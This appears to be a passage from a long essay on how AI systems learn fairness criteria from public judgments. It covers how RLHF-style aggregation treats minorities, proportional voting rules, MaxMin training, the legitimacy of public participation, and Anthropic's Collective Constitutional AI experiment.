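It is debatable whether a minority should win a proportional share at all. In an ordinary election with two options it wins nothing, so averaging gives it more than an election would. In this model, taking the median of each weight, much as Layard and Oparina preferred the median respondent's view, would give the majority every contested case. But a learned criterion makes thousands of allocations, and although most people accept losing a single vote, losing seven allocations in eight, year after year, looks more like exclusion. People can also misreport their views to move the average, and in Feffer and colleagues' model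 this tends to make the minority's position worse.

### When the data leave out what is at stake

The system in Feffer and colleagues' model knows everyone's weights. Comparisons contain less information, because they record which option a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. When the company trains the chatbot on users' comparisons, the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the advice for most users but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

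Suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the poorer 20% each gain 50. Mentioning the grants then raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, it would lower the average by 0.4. The chatbot should therefore mention the grants only in the first case if the goal is to maximise average benefit, but the comparisons are identical in both cases, with 80% of users against mentioning them and 20% in favour. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

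Criteria that account for inequality require still more information. Halpern and colleagues describe two outcomes, one worth 2 to everybody and the other worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare ranks the first higher because 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1. If each person makes a single comparison, half will choose each outcome. An indifferent population answering at random would also divide evenly, so the data would look the same whether nobody minded which outcome was chosen or half the people stood to lose from the second. Asking more people one question each would not resolve this, because it would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

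A lopsided result can also come from different kinds of population. If 70% of answers favour one outcome, everyone may lean mildly towards it and choose it seven times in ten. Or 70% of people may always choose it and the other 30% never do, so the same people lose every time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart.

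### What the Borda count does to minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, under ideal conditions, fitting a single reward model amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each option by its average chance of being preferred to the others. In effect, the method counts where each person ranks an option rather than how much they benefit from it, so someone whose livelihood depends on their first choice has the same influence as someone who only slightly prefers theirs.

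A learned criterion does not always harm minorities. Suppose an AI system must pick one dish for a shared meal from beef stew, vegetable curry and plain rice. Sixty per cent of the diners rank stew first, curry second and rice last. The other 40 per cent are vegetarians, who rank curry first, rice second and stew last.

Forty percent of diners prefer curry to stew and all of them prefer it to rice, so curry averages 70%. Sixty percent prefer stew to each of the other dishes, so stew averages 60%, and rice averages 20%. The Borda count therefore picks curry, which everyone can eat, even though a majority prefers stew. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule tends to favour broadly acceptable options over divisive ones.

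But the vegetarians' protection depends on which options are offered. Without rice, stew beats curry by 60% to 40%, even though nobody's opinion of either dish has changed and rice was never going to win. When people compare a chatbot's answers, the options usually come from a language model, so whether a minority's preferred answer wins can depend on what other answers the model happened to generate.

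A common shortcut would also remove the protection. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers label each pair of answers with the majority's choice and discard the size of the majority before fitting the reward model. The learned scores then rank options by how many majority contests they win. Stew wins two contests and curry wins one, so the vegetarians go hungry, although the diners gave the same answers as before.

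Siththaranjan and colleagues identify conditions under which comparisons give the same ranking as average benefit. Roughly, people's benefits must vary around the average in the same way for every option. That may be close to true of two summaries of a news article, but it is false of the Pell Grant advice, which matters a great deal to some students and hardly at all to others. They also warn that simply giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. Such a system would reward anyone with a strong enough wish to deprive someone else. Still, a criterion that ignores how much people have at stake leaves out a poor student's need for a grant as well as a bigot's passion.

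### Signs of the problem in language models

Research on existing language models suggests that training on human feedback can push minority views aside in practice. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which presents a test of how well models represent different viewpoints, reviews studies that found such training concentrates models' answers to survey questions on a few options, makes their output less varied, and can tilt it towards majority or culturally dominant perspectives. These studies mostly concern the variety of what chatbots write, rather than decisions such as who gets a place in a treatment programme, and they do not measure the harm to people who hold minority views.

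Part of the problem may lie in the options people are given to compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) observes that most attempts to serve people with conflicting values rely on data sets in which people choose their preferred response from a set. If none of the responses expresses a minority's view, its members can only pick the one they dislike least, and that choice will count as their preference. The Moral Machine had a similar defect, since its players could not choose to treat men and women equally.

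Comparisons of single cases can also hide people's concern for equality. Suppose an official has one good to hand out today and another tomorrow, and two people would benefit equally from either. Someone who cares about equality wants each person to get one, but has no reason to favour either person when a researcher asks about today's good and tomorrow's separately. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses such an example to prove that these comparisons can completely fail to reveal that someone prioritises equality.

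The simulated kidney exchange has the same gap. Many participants may have had good reasons for choosing the younger of two patients, but nobody asked them whether the same 70-year-old should lose every tie.

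## Can minorities be protected within the method?

A rule that kept track of past decisions could stop the same 70-year-old from losing every tie, and researchers have studied voting rules that do something similar for groups of respondents. Developers can also discard prejudiced judgments before combining the rest, train a system to do better for whichever group it serves worst, or give different groups different systems. These methods can all help, but each needs a standard, such as which judgments are prejudiced or how much a minority is owed, and it is hard to see how that standard could come from the same judgments it is meant to correct.

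### Laundering the judgments

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to utilitarianism by imagining a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing the minority is present upsets them. If the majority is large enough, removing the minority could produce the greatest total satisfaction. Chang (2000) points out in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that giving prejudice less weight would not solve this. Suppose a million people would each gain 1 point from the removal of 50 others, who would each lose 1,000. The gains total 1,000,000 and the losses 50,000. If prejudice counted for a tenth as much as other motives, the gains would fall to 100,000 but still exceed the losses. Unless prejudice is given no weight at all, a majority that is large enough relative to the minority will always gain more than the minority loses.

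The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed not counting certain preferences, a practice he named in *Laundering preferences* (1986). The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and wanted to exclude every "external" preference, meaning a preference about what other people get. For example, a white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, or because he has contempt for Black people. Dworkin would count the preference based on self-interest and ignore the one based on contempt, since otherwise people's prospects would depend on how much others respect them. H. L. A. Hart objected that this undercounts the people who hold external preferences.

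Dworkin's filter does not work for fairness judgments. These are mostly about what other people should get, so applying the filter strictly would leave almost no data. Harsanyi's filter would leave plenty, but it depends on people's motives. A questionnaire that records a preference for a younger patient over an older one does not show whether the respondent dislikes old people.

The health economist Jeff Richardson has proposed "laundering" the public values collected in surveys, which means filtering out objectionable ones before a health system acts on them. In Oregon's telephone survey, many people who gave life in a wheelchair a low rating were probably sincere and meant no harm, so a filter for malice would have missed their ratings. A filter that removed any rating that lowered disabled patients' priority would have caught them, whatever the motive. But its designer would first have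 to decide that disability should not lower a patient's claim, and would also need a way to keep the reasonable judgment that severe pain makes life worse.

### Giving a minority its share of decisions

Suppose respondents face ten decisions about which of two patients should get a scarce treatment, and each time the same 70% favor one patient and the same 30% favor the other. Under majority rule, the 30% get their way in none of the decisions. In Feffer and colleagues' model, averaging the two groups' preference vectors would give the 30% their way in about 2.6 decisions if the vectors were at right angles. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules that guarantee them three.

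One of these rules, which builds on work by the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén in the 1890s, works as if respondents were buying decisions, with each decision going to the side that can pay for it first. Suppose ten respondents receive coins at the same steady rate and each decision costs 21 coins. The seven in the majority can afford a decision when each of them has received 3 coins, then again at 6, 9 and so on. The three in the minority can afford one when each has received 7 coins, then again at 14 and 21. The majority therefore wins the first two decisions and the minority wins the third. After ten decisions, the majority has won seven and the minority three.

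The rule works without anyone specifying who the minority is. Any group of respondents who consistently agree gets a guarantee in proportion to its size, and a group that agrees less often gets a smaller one. If 30% of respondents agreed on only 50 of 100 decisions, the rule would guarantee 15 decisions that at least one of them supports.

Chandak and colleagues tried proportional rules on the Moral Machine data. Each player had answered only about 13 questions, too few for an accurate individual model, so the researchers fitted one model to each of 197 countries and used its predictions as that country's vote. They ran 100 rounds, each with 100 possible outcomes. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country. In 84% of rounds, it picked the same outcome as a simple count of votes. The proportional rules distributed satisfaction much more equally,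 and countries among the least satisfied got their way more often. The researchers had chosen outcomes that made the countries disagree, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary cases. Treating each country as one voter also hid the minorities within it.

Taking turns can make decisions inconsistent, because two patients with identical claims can get different answers if one of them needs treatment when it is the minority's turn to decide. The rules also give a decision that matters enormously to a group the same weight as one it barely cares about. Above all, they protect people who hold unusual views, who may not be the people at risk. If the 30% believe that disabled patients should go to the back of the queue, they will still get to make three decisions in ten.

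### Helping the worst-served group

When developers pool everyone's comparisons, a group's influence depends on how often it appears in the data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) treats this as unfair in itself. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) keep the groups separate. Their algorithm uses several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in small steps, each meant to raise the score of the group that is currently worst served. *Projection Optimization* (2025) relates this method to one case of a more general family of objectives, p = −∞, where only the worst-off count.

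The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two conflicting sets of tastes. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were the same size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times larger. With equal groups, MaxMin training raised the share of answers that beat the original model's from 52% to 60% by one group's standards and from 56% to 57.5% by the other's. The test used only 50 prompts. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted film reviews to be positive and the minority wanted them to be short. MaxMin training satisfied both groups, which was possible because a review can be both positive and short.

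Very small groups benefit less from MaxMin training. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before MaxMin training brought it near parity. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so a small group's model is inaccurate. Their own method learns the traits that groups commonly care about from everyone's comparisons, and uses a group's own comparisons only to estimate how much weight that group gives each trait. This raised win rates by up to 20%, but it requires developers to know which group each annotator belongs to.

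It is also hard to tell which group is worst served, because that means comparing scores that come from different people's choices. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their model, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over the possible answers. Such a group may be badly served, or it may not mind much which answer it gets.

Giving strict priority to the worst-served group can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose a change would raise 1% of users from 3 points to 4 and lower the other 99% from 9 to 5. MaxMin training would select the change because it raises the lowest score. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) analyses a less extreme approach, which guarantees every group a minimum and then maximizes the average. The system would reject the change if the minimum were 3 points and accept it if the minimum were 4. The method takes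 the minimum as given, so somebody has to decide what each group is owed.

### Juries and separate systems

Gordon and colleagues (2022) designed *Jury Learning* to show developers whose views a system follows. They applied it to judging which online comments are toxic, a question on which annotators often disagree. The system predicts how each annotator would rate a comment. A moderator then describes a jury, for example six men and six women split equally among four racial groups. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts their ratings, and reports the median jury's verdict and how the jurors divided.

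Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries whose share of non-White members was, on average, 2.9 times that of the pool of annotators behind an ordinary classifier. These juries reversed 13.6% of the classifier's decisions. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed than about the rest. Publishing a jury's composition would let users object to something specific, which they cannot easily do with a pooled model. But the median jury can still outvote a minority, even if the display clearly shows the minority's dissent. The moderator also chooses the jury, and Gordon and colleagues accept that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier.

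Many cases don't need a single verdict. Two forums can apply different standards to the same joke, and a chatbot can answer two users differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a way to tailor choices to groups that may overlap, and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. When everyone was served from the same mix of coffees, the worst-served group would have got 28% more benefit from the fixed mix that suited it best. When the choice could depend on a person's groups, the corresponding figure was 8%. The method requires developers to list the groups before training begins.

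Separate systems for each group can handle differences in taste, such as how people like their coffee, but they cannot settle competing claims to the same thing. Suppose one group thinks a donor lung should go to the most urgent patient, another thinks it should go to the patient likely to survive longest, and a hospital ranks each group's patients by that group's own rule. When a lung arrives, the hospital must still choose between the patients at the top of the two lists, and any procedure it uses is a rule for both groups. Reserving seven lungs in ten for one group and three for the other is also a shared rule, and under it a patient could die because their group's lungs had run out while a much healthier patient in the other group received one.

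### Can people set the standard too?

In a town where 70% of people are prejudiced against the other 30%, a designer who wants to remove prejudiced judgments could ask residents which judgments are prejudiced, but most will say their own are fine. Asking how much influence the minority should have leads to a similar problem. Combining the answers by majority vote lets the majority decide what the minority is owed, while combining them proportionally already assumes that the minority is owed a proportional share.

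Statistical methods can avoid part of this circularity. Phragmén's rule needs no list of minorities, and Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm finds groups in the data, although developers set the number of groups. But both methods detect only differences in people's answers, which cannot distinguish a persecuted minority from one that wants to persecute others. Zhong and colleagues say that the groups, their weights and the admissibility of their preferences are "externally specified". Harsanyi made a similar admission about utilitarianism. He thought people could reason out what follows from a commitment to humanity's common interests, but could not prove that anyone must have that commitment.

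An obvious reply is that people can be asked about these standards too. In *Achieving Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in Sub-Saharan Africa (SSA)*, Otim, Almarzouqi and colleagues (2020) argue that community representatives should help decide what goes into a health system's social welfare function and how much weight each element gets. In the Pittsburgh food project, participants said how much each group's votes should count.

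In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask people which options they find acceptable as well as which they prefer. Under one of their rules, a group with 30% of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and agree that more than 70% of the options are better. The researchers compared this rule with accepting every option that a majority approves. In 50 of 319 sets of AI answers to ethical questions, the majority standard accepted at least one answer that a minority could have blocked. Asking what people can accept therefore reveals objections that majority approval hides. But the researchers chose how large a group must be to block an option, and they leave the level of support an option needs to be set separately for each application. In another of their tests, the options were possible kidney recipients, so the veto would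 have let a minority of respondents block patients.

The reply is strongest when people's general standards are better than their judgments about particular cases. Someone who rates life in a wheelchair at 50 may readily agree that wheelchair users know more about it, and that a health service should not discriminate against them. Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act at about the time Oregon was collecting its ratings, and the Act later stopped the state's first plan. Using one of the public's commitments to correct another is no more circular than reflective equilibrium. When nearly everybody accepts a standard, such as ignoring a patient's sex, it matters little how the designer combines the answers.

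Asking the public again helps much less when people disagree about the standard itself. Suppose 70% of people want majority rule and 30% want proportionality. A majority vote on the question would select majority rule, and the minority would win none of the next ten decisions. A proportional vote would apply majority rule to seven of the decisions and proportionality to three, and the minority would win about one of those three. A designer who thinks the minority is owed three decisions has to defend that figure on other grounds, and so does a designer who thinks it is owed none. Pooling the data without any protection for the minority needs the same kind of defense.

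## Does public participation make a learned criterion legitimate?

A designer who cannot prove how much influence a minority is owed may argue instead that the public should decide. This argument from participation relies on the bridge premise that people have a right to decide which criterion governs them, so it could succeed even if the public is wrong about what is fair. If it succeeds, it shows that the criterion is legitimate, meaning that there is a right to impose it on people who disagree with it.

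### The argument at full strength

Suppose a city plans to use an AI system to allocate places in an addiction treatment programme. Anna thinks each place should go to whoever would benefit most, and Ben thinks it should go to whoever is worst off. Both have thought hard about it, and neither expects ever to need a place. The city still has to give the next place to someone. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls this situation the "circumstances of politics". Latham-Gambi explains in *The Circumstances of Politics* that it consists of two facts about modern societies: citizens feel the need for a common decision, and they disagree about what it should be.

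Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but thinks it is a fallacy to infer that they should be in charge. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, yet the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. If the city let its ethicist decide, and Ben sincerely doubted that the ethicist was an expert, the ethicist's expertise could not justify the decision to him. Estlund doesn't let every doubt count, though. Someone who believes their own race should rule the others cannot defeat a justification by rejecting it.

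If expertise cannot settle the matter, the way people decide might. Waldron defends majority voting because it gives everyone's view the same weight. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber, 2002) quotes his claim that this is "a way of respecting persons" as well as a useful device for acting together. Suppose the city votes and Ben's side wins. If Anna, who maintains the software, quietly switches the system to her own criterion, she puts her judgment above everyone else's. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) defends the claim that when everyone has had an equal say in making a rule, people who disobey it fail to respect the others' equality.

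Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, adds that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Anna may never see Ben's criterion as treating patients equally, but she can see that she and Ben each had one vote. The philosopher Fabienne Peter also values what people learn from making decisions democratically. She wants the process to be fair about whose knowledge is taken seriously, as well as whose votes are counted. On all these views, Anna can continue to think the criterion is unfair and still have a duty not to interfere with it.

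### Why a fair vote may not be enough

Christiano thinks there are limits to what a vote can justify. A democratic assembly has authority because it treats people publicly as equals, so it loses that authority when it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights. Even a small violation counts, such as barring one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. By the same reasoning, a vote to rank patients by religion would not bind the people who run the AI system. But this limit applies only to clear violations. A patient who loses a place because p is 0.5 instead of 0.4 could hardly claim that the city had violated a basic right.

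Estlund objects that equal influence is too easy to achieve. If the city drew its criterion from a hat, Anna and Ben would have equal influence over the result because neither would have any. He concludes that a democratic decision owes part of its authority to the procedure's tendency to get things right, and compares it to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convict just because the jailer disagrees with the verdict, even if the jury was wrong. But if courts convicted people at random, it is hard to see why the jailer should carry out the sentences. Democracy has to beat chance and be the most accurate of the methods that people with reasonable views can all accept, though it need not be the most accurate method overall.

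Defenders of pure procedure reply that a lottery is fair in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out several versions of this reply, including Christiano's view that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. A vote, unlike a lottery, also depends on what people think.

This reply seems right, but if Estlund is also right that accuracy matters, surveys still have to meet his requirement. The public's judgments are probably better than chance on which factors to ignore, but perhaps not on the exact value of p. Estlund also expects democracy's modest accuracy to come from people reasoning with one another, not from adding up votes as in Condorcet's theorem, which he thinks cannot apply to real democracies. People who each fill in a questionnaire alone do not reason with one another.

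### The right to rule and public acceptance

Sociologists often use "legitimacy" differently, to mean people's belief that those in power hold it rightfully. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) adopts this meaning and distinguishes it from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis if the public did not accept anyone's right to set its objectives. Abiri recommends making the rules in institutions that people already recognise, explaining them in familiar forms, and giving people a credible way to challenge decisions.

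People can accept a criterion that has no right to govern them. Abiri cites research in which Chinese respondents considered policies, including online censorship, more legitimate when they had proper legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect. If legal form can make censorship more acceptable, acceptance alone cannot show that anyone has a right to censor. People can also reject a rule that does have legitimate authority, for instance if a false rumour turns them against a rule they had made fairly.

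A company that publicises a large survey might make its system more popular without gaining any right to impose it. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations hold consultations that give people no real voice. Abiri also doubts how much Meta's Oversight Board can achieve. This court-like body reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. It may improve how Meta uses its power over public speech, but it cannot justify Meta having that power. Likewise, a survey can help a developer choose a fairness criterion, but it cannot give the developer the right to make that choice.

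### Is answering a survey a form of participation?

Philosophers developed the argument from participation for citizens who vote. It would carry over to people who answer surveys only if several conditions held:

- They know what their answers will decide.
- They have an equal say.
- They can hear and answer one another's reasons.
- The result binds whoever runs the system.
- People can contest the criterion later and get it revised.

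Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, met almost none of these. Users typed in a situation and received a moral verdict. Jiang and colleagues had trained it on many situations paired with people's judgments. Much of the material came from Reddit, including the forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Three paid online workers judged whether each moral verdict written by a model was plausible, and the majority view counted as correct.

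Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, called this approach "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to take part or argue back. They also rejected Jiang and colleagues' description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, because they held that any model that produces moral judgments is prescribing. That goes slightly too far, since a model could produce a descriptive claim such as "Most of our annotators would disapprove". But Delphi's answer to a question about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was only "It's bad", which didn't specify whose opinion this was or whether "bad" meant unhealthy or immoral. The website carried a notice against using the answers as advice.

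People can exercise a right to decide only if they know that their answers will inform a decision. People who posted on Reddit about a quarrel had no reason to think they were helping to set moral standards for a machine, whereas participants in the lung network's exercise knew they were helping to set weights for lung allocation. Surveys of the general public are a harder case, because someone willing to rate steps on a life-satisfaction scale for a polling firm might take more care, or refuse, if the ratings would determine who got treatment.

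A random sample gives everyone an equal chance of selection, which may be close enough to an equal say, but it doesn't settle which public to sample. Equal treatment is also worth little if people have no influence. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that an AI system that ignores everybody treats everybody equally. They therefore suggest testing systems for a property that social choice theorists call participation, which requires that stating your preferences never gives you a worse result than staying silent.

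Some natural ways of combining survey answers fail this test. Suppose three people rate the importance of urgency and survival from 0 to 10. All three give urgency 5, and they give survival 1, 4 and 8. The median ratings are 5 for urgency and 4 for survival, so urgency counts for more. Two more people then join the survey, and each gives urgency 10 and survival 9. The medians become 5 and 8, so survival now counts for more, even though both newcomers rated urgency higher. They would have got the result they wanted by not taking part. With averages instead of medians, the final ratings would have been 7 for urgency and 6.2 for survival, so urgency would still have counted for more.

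It is also debatable whether people are owed an equal say here. Christiano thinks an equal say is most clearly just where people have roughly equal stakes, as they often do in a country's whole system of laws and public services. Stakes in a single allocation system are less equal, because a patient's life may depend on it while most of the public never notices it.

**Exchanging reasons.** Talat and colleagues argue that moral views, unlike guesses at the weight of an ox, develop through argument and dissent. A model trained on average American opinion in the early nineteenth century would have reflected the majority's view over the abolitionists', and nobody could have changed its output by debating with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont holds a related view, that democracy treats citizens as people to whom decisions must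 be justified and not merely as suppliers of information, which is mostly what survey respondents are.

In most of the research on learned criteria, nobody had promised to use the results. The lung network's board made the final decision on the weights, and the players in DeepMind's investment game had a binding vote only on their next round. AI companies have also run public consultations, and for each one it matters whether the company could have disregarded the answer.

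**Contesting and revising.** A fitted welfare function is easier to contest than Delphi because its owner can publish it. A patient who lost a place could see that p was 0.5, work out that 0.4 would have reversed the decision, and argue for the lower figure. Delphi offered no such number to dispute, and Talat and colleagues complain that its judgments express a supposed common sense that no individual holds or answers for. But publishing a formula achieves little unless somebody has a duty to hear the complaint and the power to change the number, and the statistical method provides neither.

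Ordinary elections do not fully meet these conditions either. Many voters know little about the policies they are choosing, and many never discuss them with anyone who disagrees. But elections are held regularly, so the losers can campaign to reverse the result. Survey respondents who regret their answers get another chance only if the developer decides to run another survey.

### Doubts about asking for more participation

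Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn against treating more participation as an easy fix in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). They argue that machine learning already depends on a vast amount of participation, much of it from people who label data for low pay or who don't realise that their activity online is training a model. A workshop can extract more unpaid work while improving the company's reputation, which they call "participation-washing". They favour long-term relationships in which affected people gain some power. Bachmann and colleagues accept a similar criticism and conclude that people should influence a system's objectives and design as well as supply its data.

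This is a strong objection to superficial consultation, but the lasting relationships that the Pittsburgh food project could build with two dozen people would be very difficult to build with two million. And the more power a small group has, the more it resembles another set of unelected decision makers, so deep participation for a few can conflict with an equal say for everyone.

Himmelreich goes further in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). He argues that calls for broader participation do not answer a genuine demand for legitimacy, and that such participation duplicates the work of institutions that already govern technology. He also argues that participation takes so much time and money that it creates injustices, and that participants can overlook moral problems. He would prefer to make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

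His doubt about whether AI needs this kind of legitimacy is convincing for a program that recommends films, since people can ignore it. It is much less convincing for donor lungs, or for systems that filter job applicants and rank speech, which Abiri argues already govern people. As for duplication, existing institutions seldom decide the questions that a learned criterion answers. Congress banned discrimination against disabled people, but it never said how many miles a point of medical priority is worth. The worry about the burden on participants is harder to answer, because people with free time will always find it easier to take part, though paying participants would help. Stronger agencies and learned criteria are also compatible, since an agency could commission a survey, decide what to do with the results, and answer to the public for that decision.

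### Other ways to make a criterion legitimate

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests designing AI systems to follow the law, even where it does not yet formally apply to them. In a working democracy, legislators answer to voters, judges give reasons, and people can appeal, so law already meets several conditions for legitimacy that a survey does not. In Oregon, an anti-discrimination law overrode a ranking based partly on how the public rated life with a disability.

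But law leaves much open. Kolt and colleagues call their approach a "lower bound" that other methods must supplement, and they acknowledge that it may be unclear which country's law a system should follow. A law may forbid a hospital from considering a patient's race without specifying how to weigh urgency against survival. A system could lawfully use many values of p.

Bachmann and colleagues would involve the public at every stage of development, including in decisions about whether to build the system, which data to use, what to optimise and whether the finished system is good enough to use. For a learned fairness criterion, the public would help make decisions that researchers have usually made alone, such as whether to fit a power mean and whether to use the mean or the median. People could also set a standard before the system is used. If five people would tolerate at most 1, 2, 3,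 4 and 50 serious errors per thousand cases, using the median would set the limit at 3, and the limit would be the same if the last person had said 5 instead of 50.

This framework has not been tested as a procedure. Bachmann and colleagues do not specify who the stakeholders are, and they admit that laypeople would need help with technical choices. They also want a democratic process to decide how much weight each group gets. That process would need its own weights, which again raises the problem of asking a divided public to choose its own aggregation rule.

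Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, look for agreement on a rule instead of averaging people's answers. If half the population favours p = 1 and half favours p = 0, the average is a criterion that nobody holds. They draw on constitutional economics, a field closely associated with James Buchanan that distinguishes choosing rules from choosing within them. People who would disagree about a particular patient might still agree in advance on a rule for funding treatments, since any of them could fall ill and unpredictable rationing could harm them all.

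Rogowski and John propose that a group including patients, doctors, politicians and experts first debate the criteria and agree on weights, along with a range around each weight that they would consider equivalent. Researchers then survey the population to check whether the weights match those of a large enough share of people, perhaps two-thirds. If they don't, the group has to justify the difference. This seems better than fitting a criterion directly to survey answers, because people exchange reasons first and the survey can reveal whether one forceful member has skewed the group's weights. However, nobody had tried the full procedure when Rogowski and John proposed it. They expect less agreement on rules that disadvantage particular groups, such as disabled patients, and concede that people in a weak position may consent to a bad rule because the alternative is worse.

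The philosopher Norman Daniels, with the physician James Sabin, developed an approach to health care rationing, called accountability for reasonableness, that does not require a vote or a survey. Decision makers must publish their decisions and their reasons, which must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Patients must be able to appeal, decision makers must revise their policies in response to new arguments, and someone must enforce these requirements. Officials keep considerable discretion and the public does not get an equal say, but each patient gets a justification, which a fitted criterion does not provide. A patient who is refused treatment and told that "the median respondent's p was 0.52" learns where the number came from but not why it is fair.

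The lung score meets these standards fairly well, since the network publishes the weights and doctors can appeal to a review board. The emergency change to the weight on distance meets them less well. On Daniels's view, the complaint that the board voted before asking for public comment would have merit even if 15% turned out to be the better weight.

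## What happened when AI companies asked the public?

Organ allocation has a public board, federal oversight and a custom of inviting comment, but an AI company can change how its chatbot treats hundreds of millions of people without asking any of them. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have each invited about 1,000 people to help decide how their models should behave.

Participants voted on rules written in plain English or ranked a chatbot's answers. Neither company asked them for a social welfare function, and a hospital could not use the results to choose between two patients. The results do show how many decisions a company makes between collecting people's judgments and changing a model.

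### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document of principles for their behaviour. Under the method it used in 2023, another model compared two answers to a prompt and picked the one that better fitted a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developers then trained the chatbot to favour the kind of answer that was picked. Anthropic's staff had compiled the principles themselves, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

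*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public for principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. They invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a trial without this filter had produced confused and off-topic suggestions. They told participants that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own.

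The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible to act on, which left 275. Anthropic acknowledges in a blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that some of these decisions were judgment calls. One of the removed statements would have restricted access to AI for people with a criminal record. That statement is about who should get what, so it is closer to a fairness judgment than much of what stayed in.

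To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software that grouped participants by how they had voted. It found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement but only 40% of the smaller group does. About 79% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.40. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement would fail and the second would pass. The rule works like Nash welfare but uses groups' approval rates instead of people's benefits, and it prevents the larger group from passing a statement through its size alone.

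However, the rule protects only the groups that the software finds. If 30 people in the smaller group all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score about 0.92. The rule also leaves out contested questions. Two of the statements that failed were that an AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A learned fairness criterion has to take a position on questions like these. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

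The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, partly because they did not know how well the training would work with a very different document. If Anthropic's staff had written down fewer ideas, public statements would have needed broader agreement to be included.

The two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and accessibility for disabled people. It also tended to describe what a chatbot should do, while Anthropic's more often described what a chatbot should avoid.

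### Did the public's principles change the model?

The researchers trained two fairly small models that differed only in their constitution, one based on the public's principles and the other on Anthropic's. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge, against 72.4% for the Anthropic model, and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 85.2%. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The result on harm is harder to interpret, because Huang and colleagues report a barely significant gap of 22 points but call the measure harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another. Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference.

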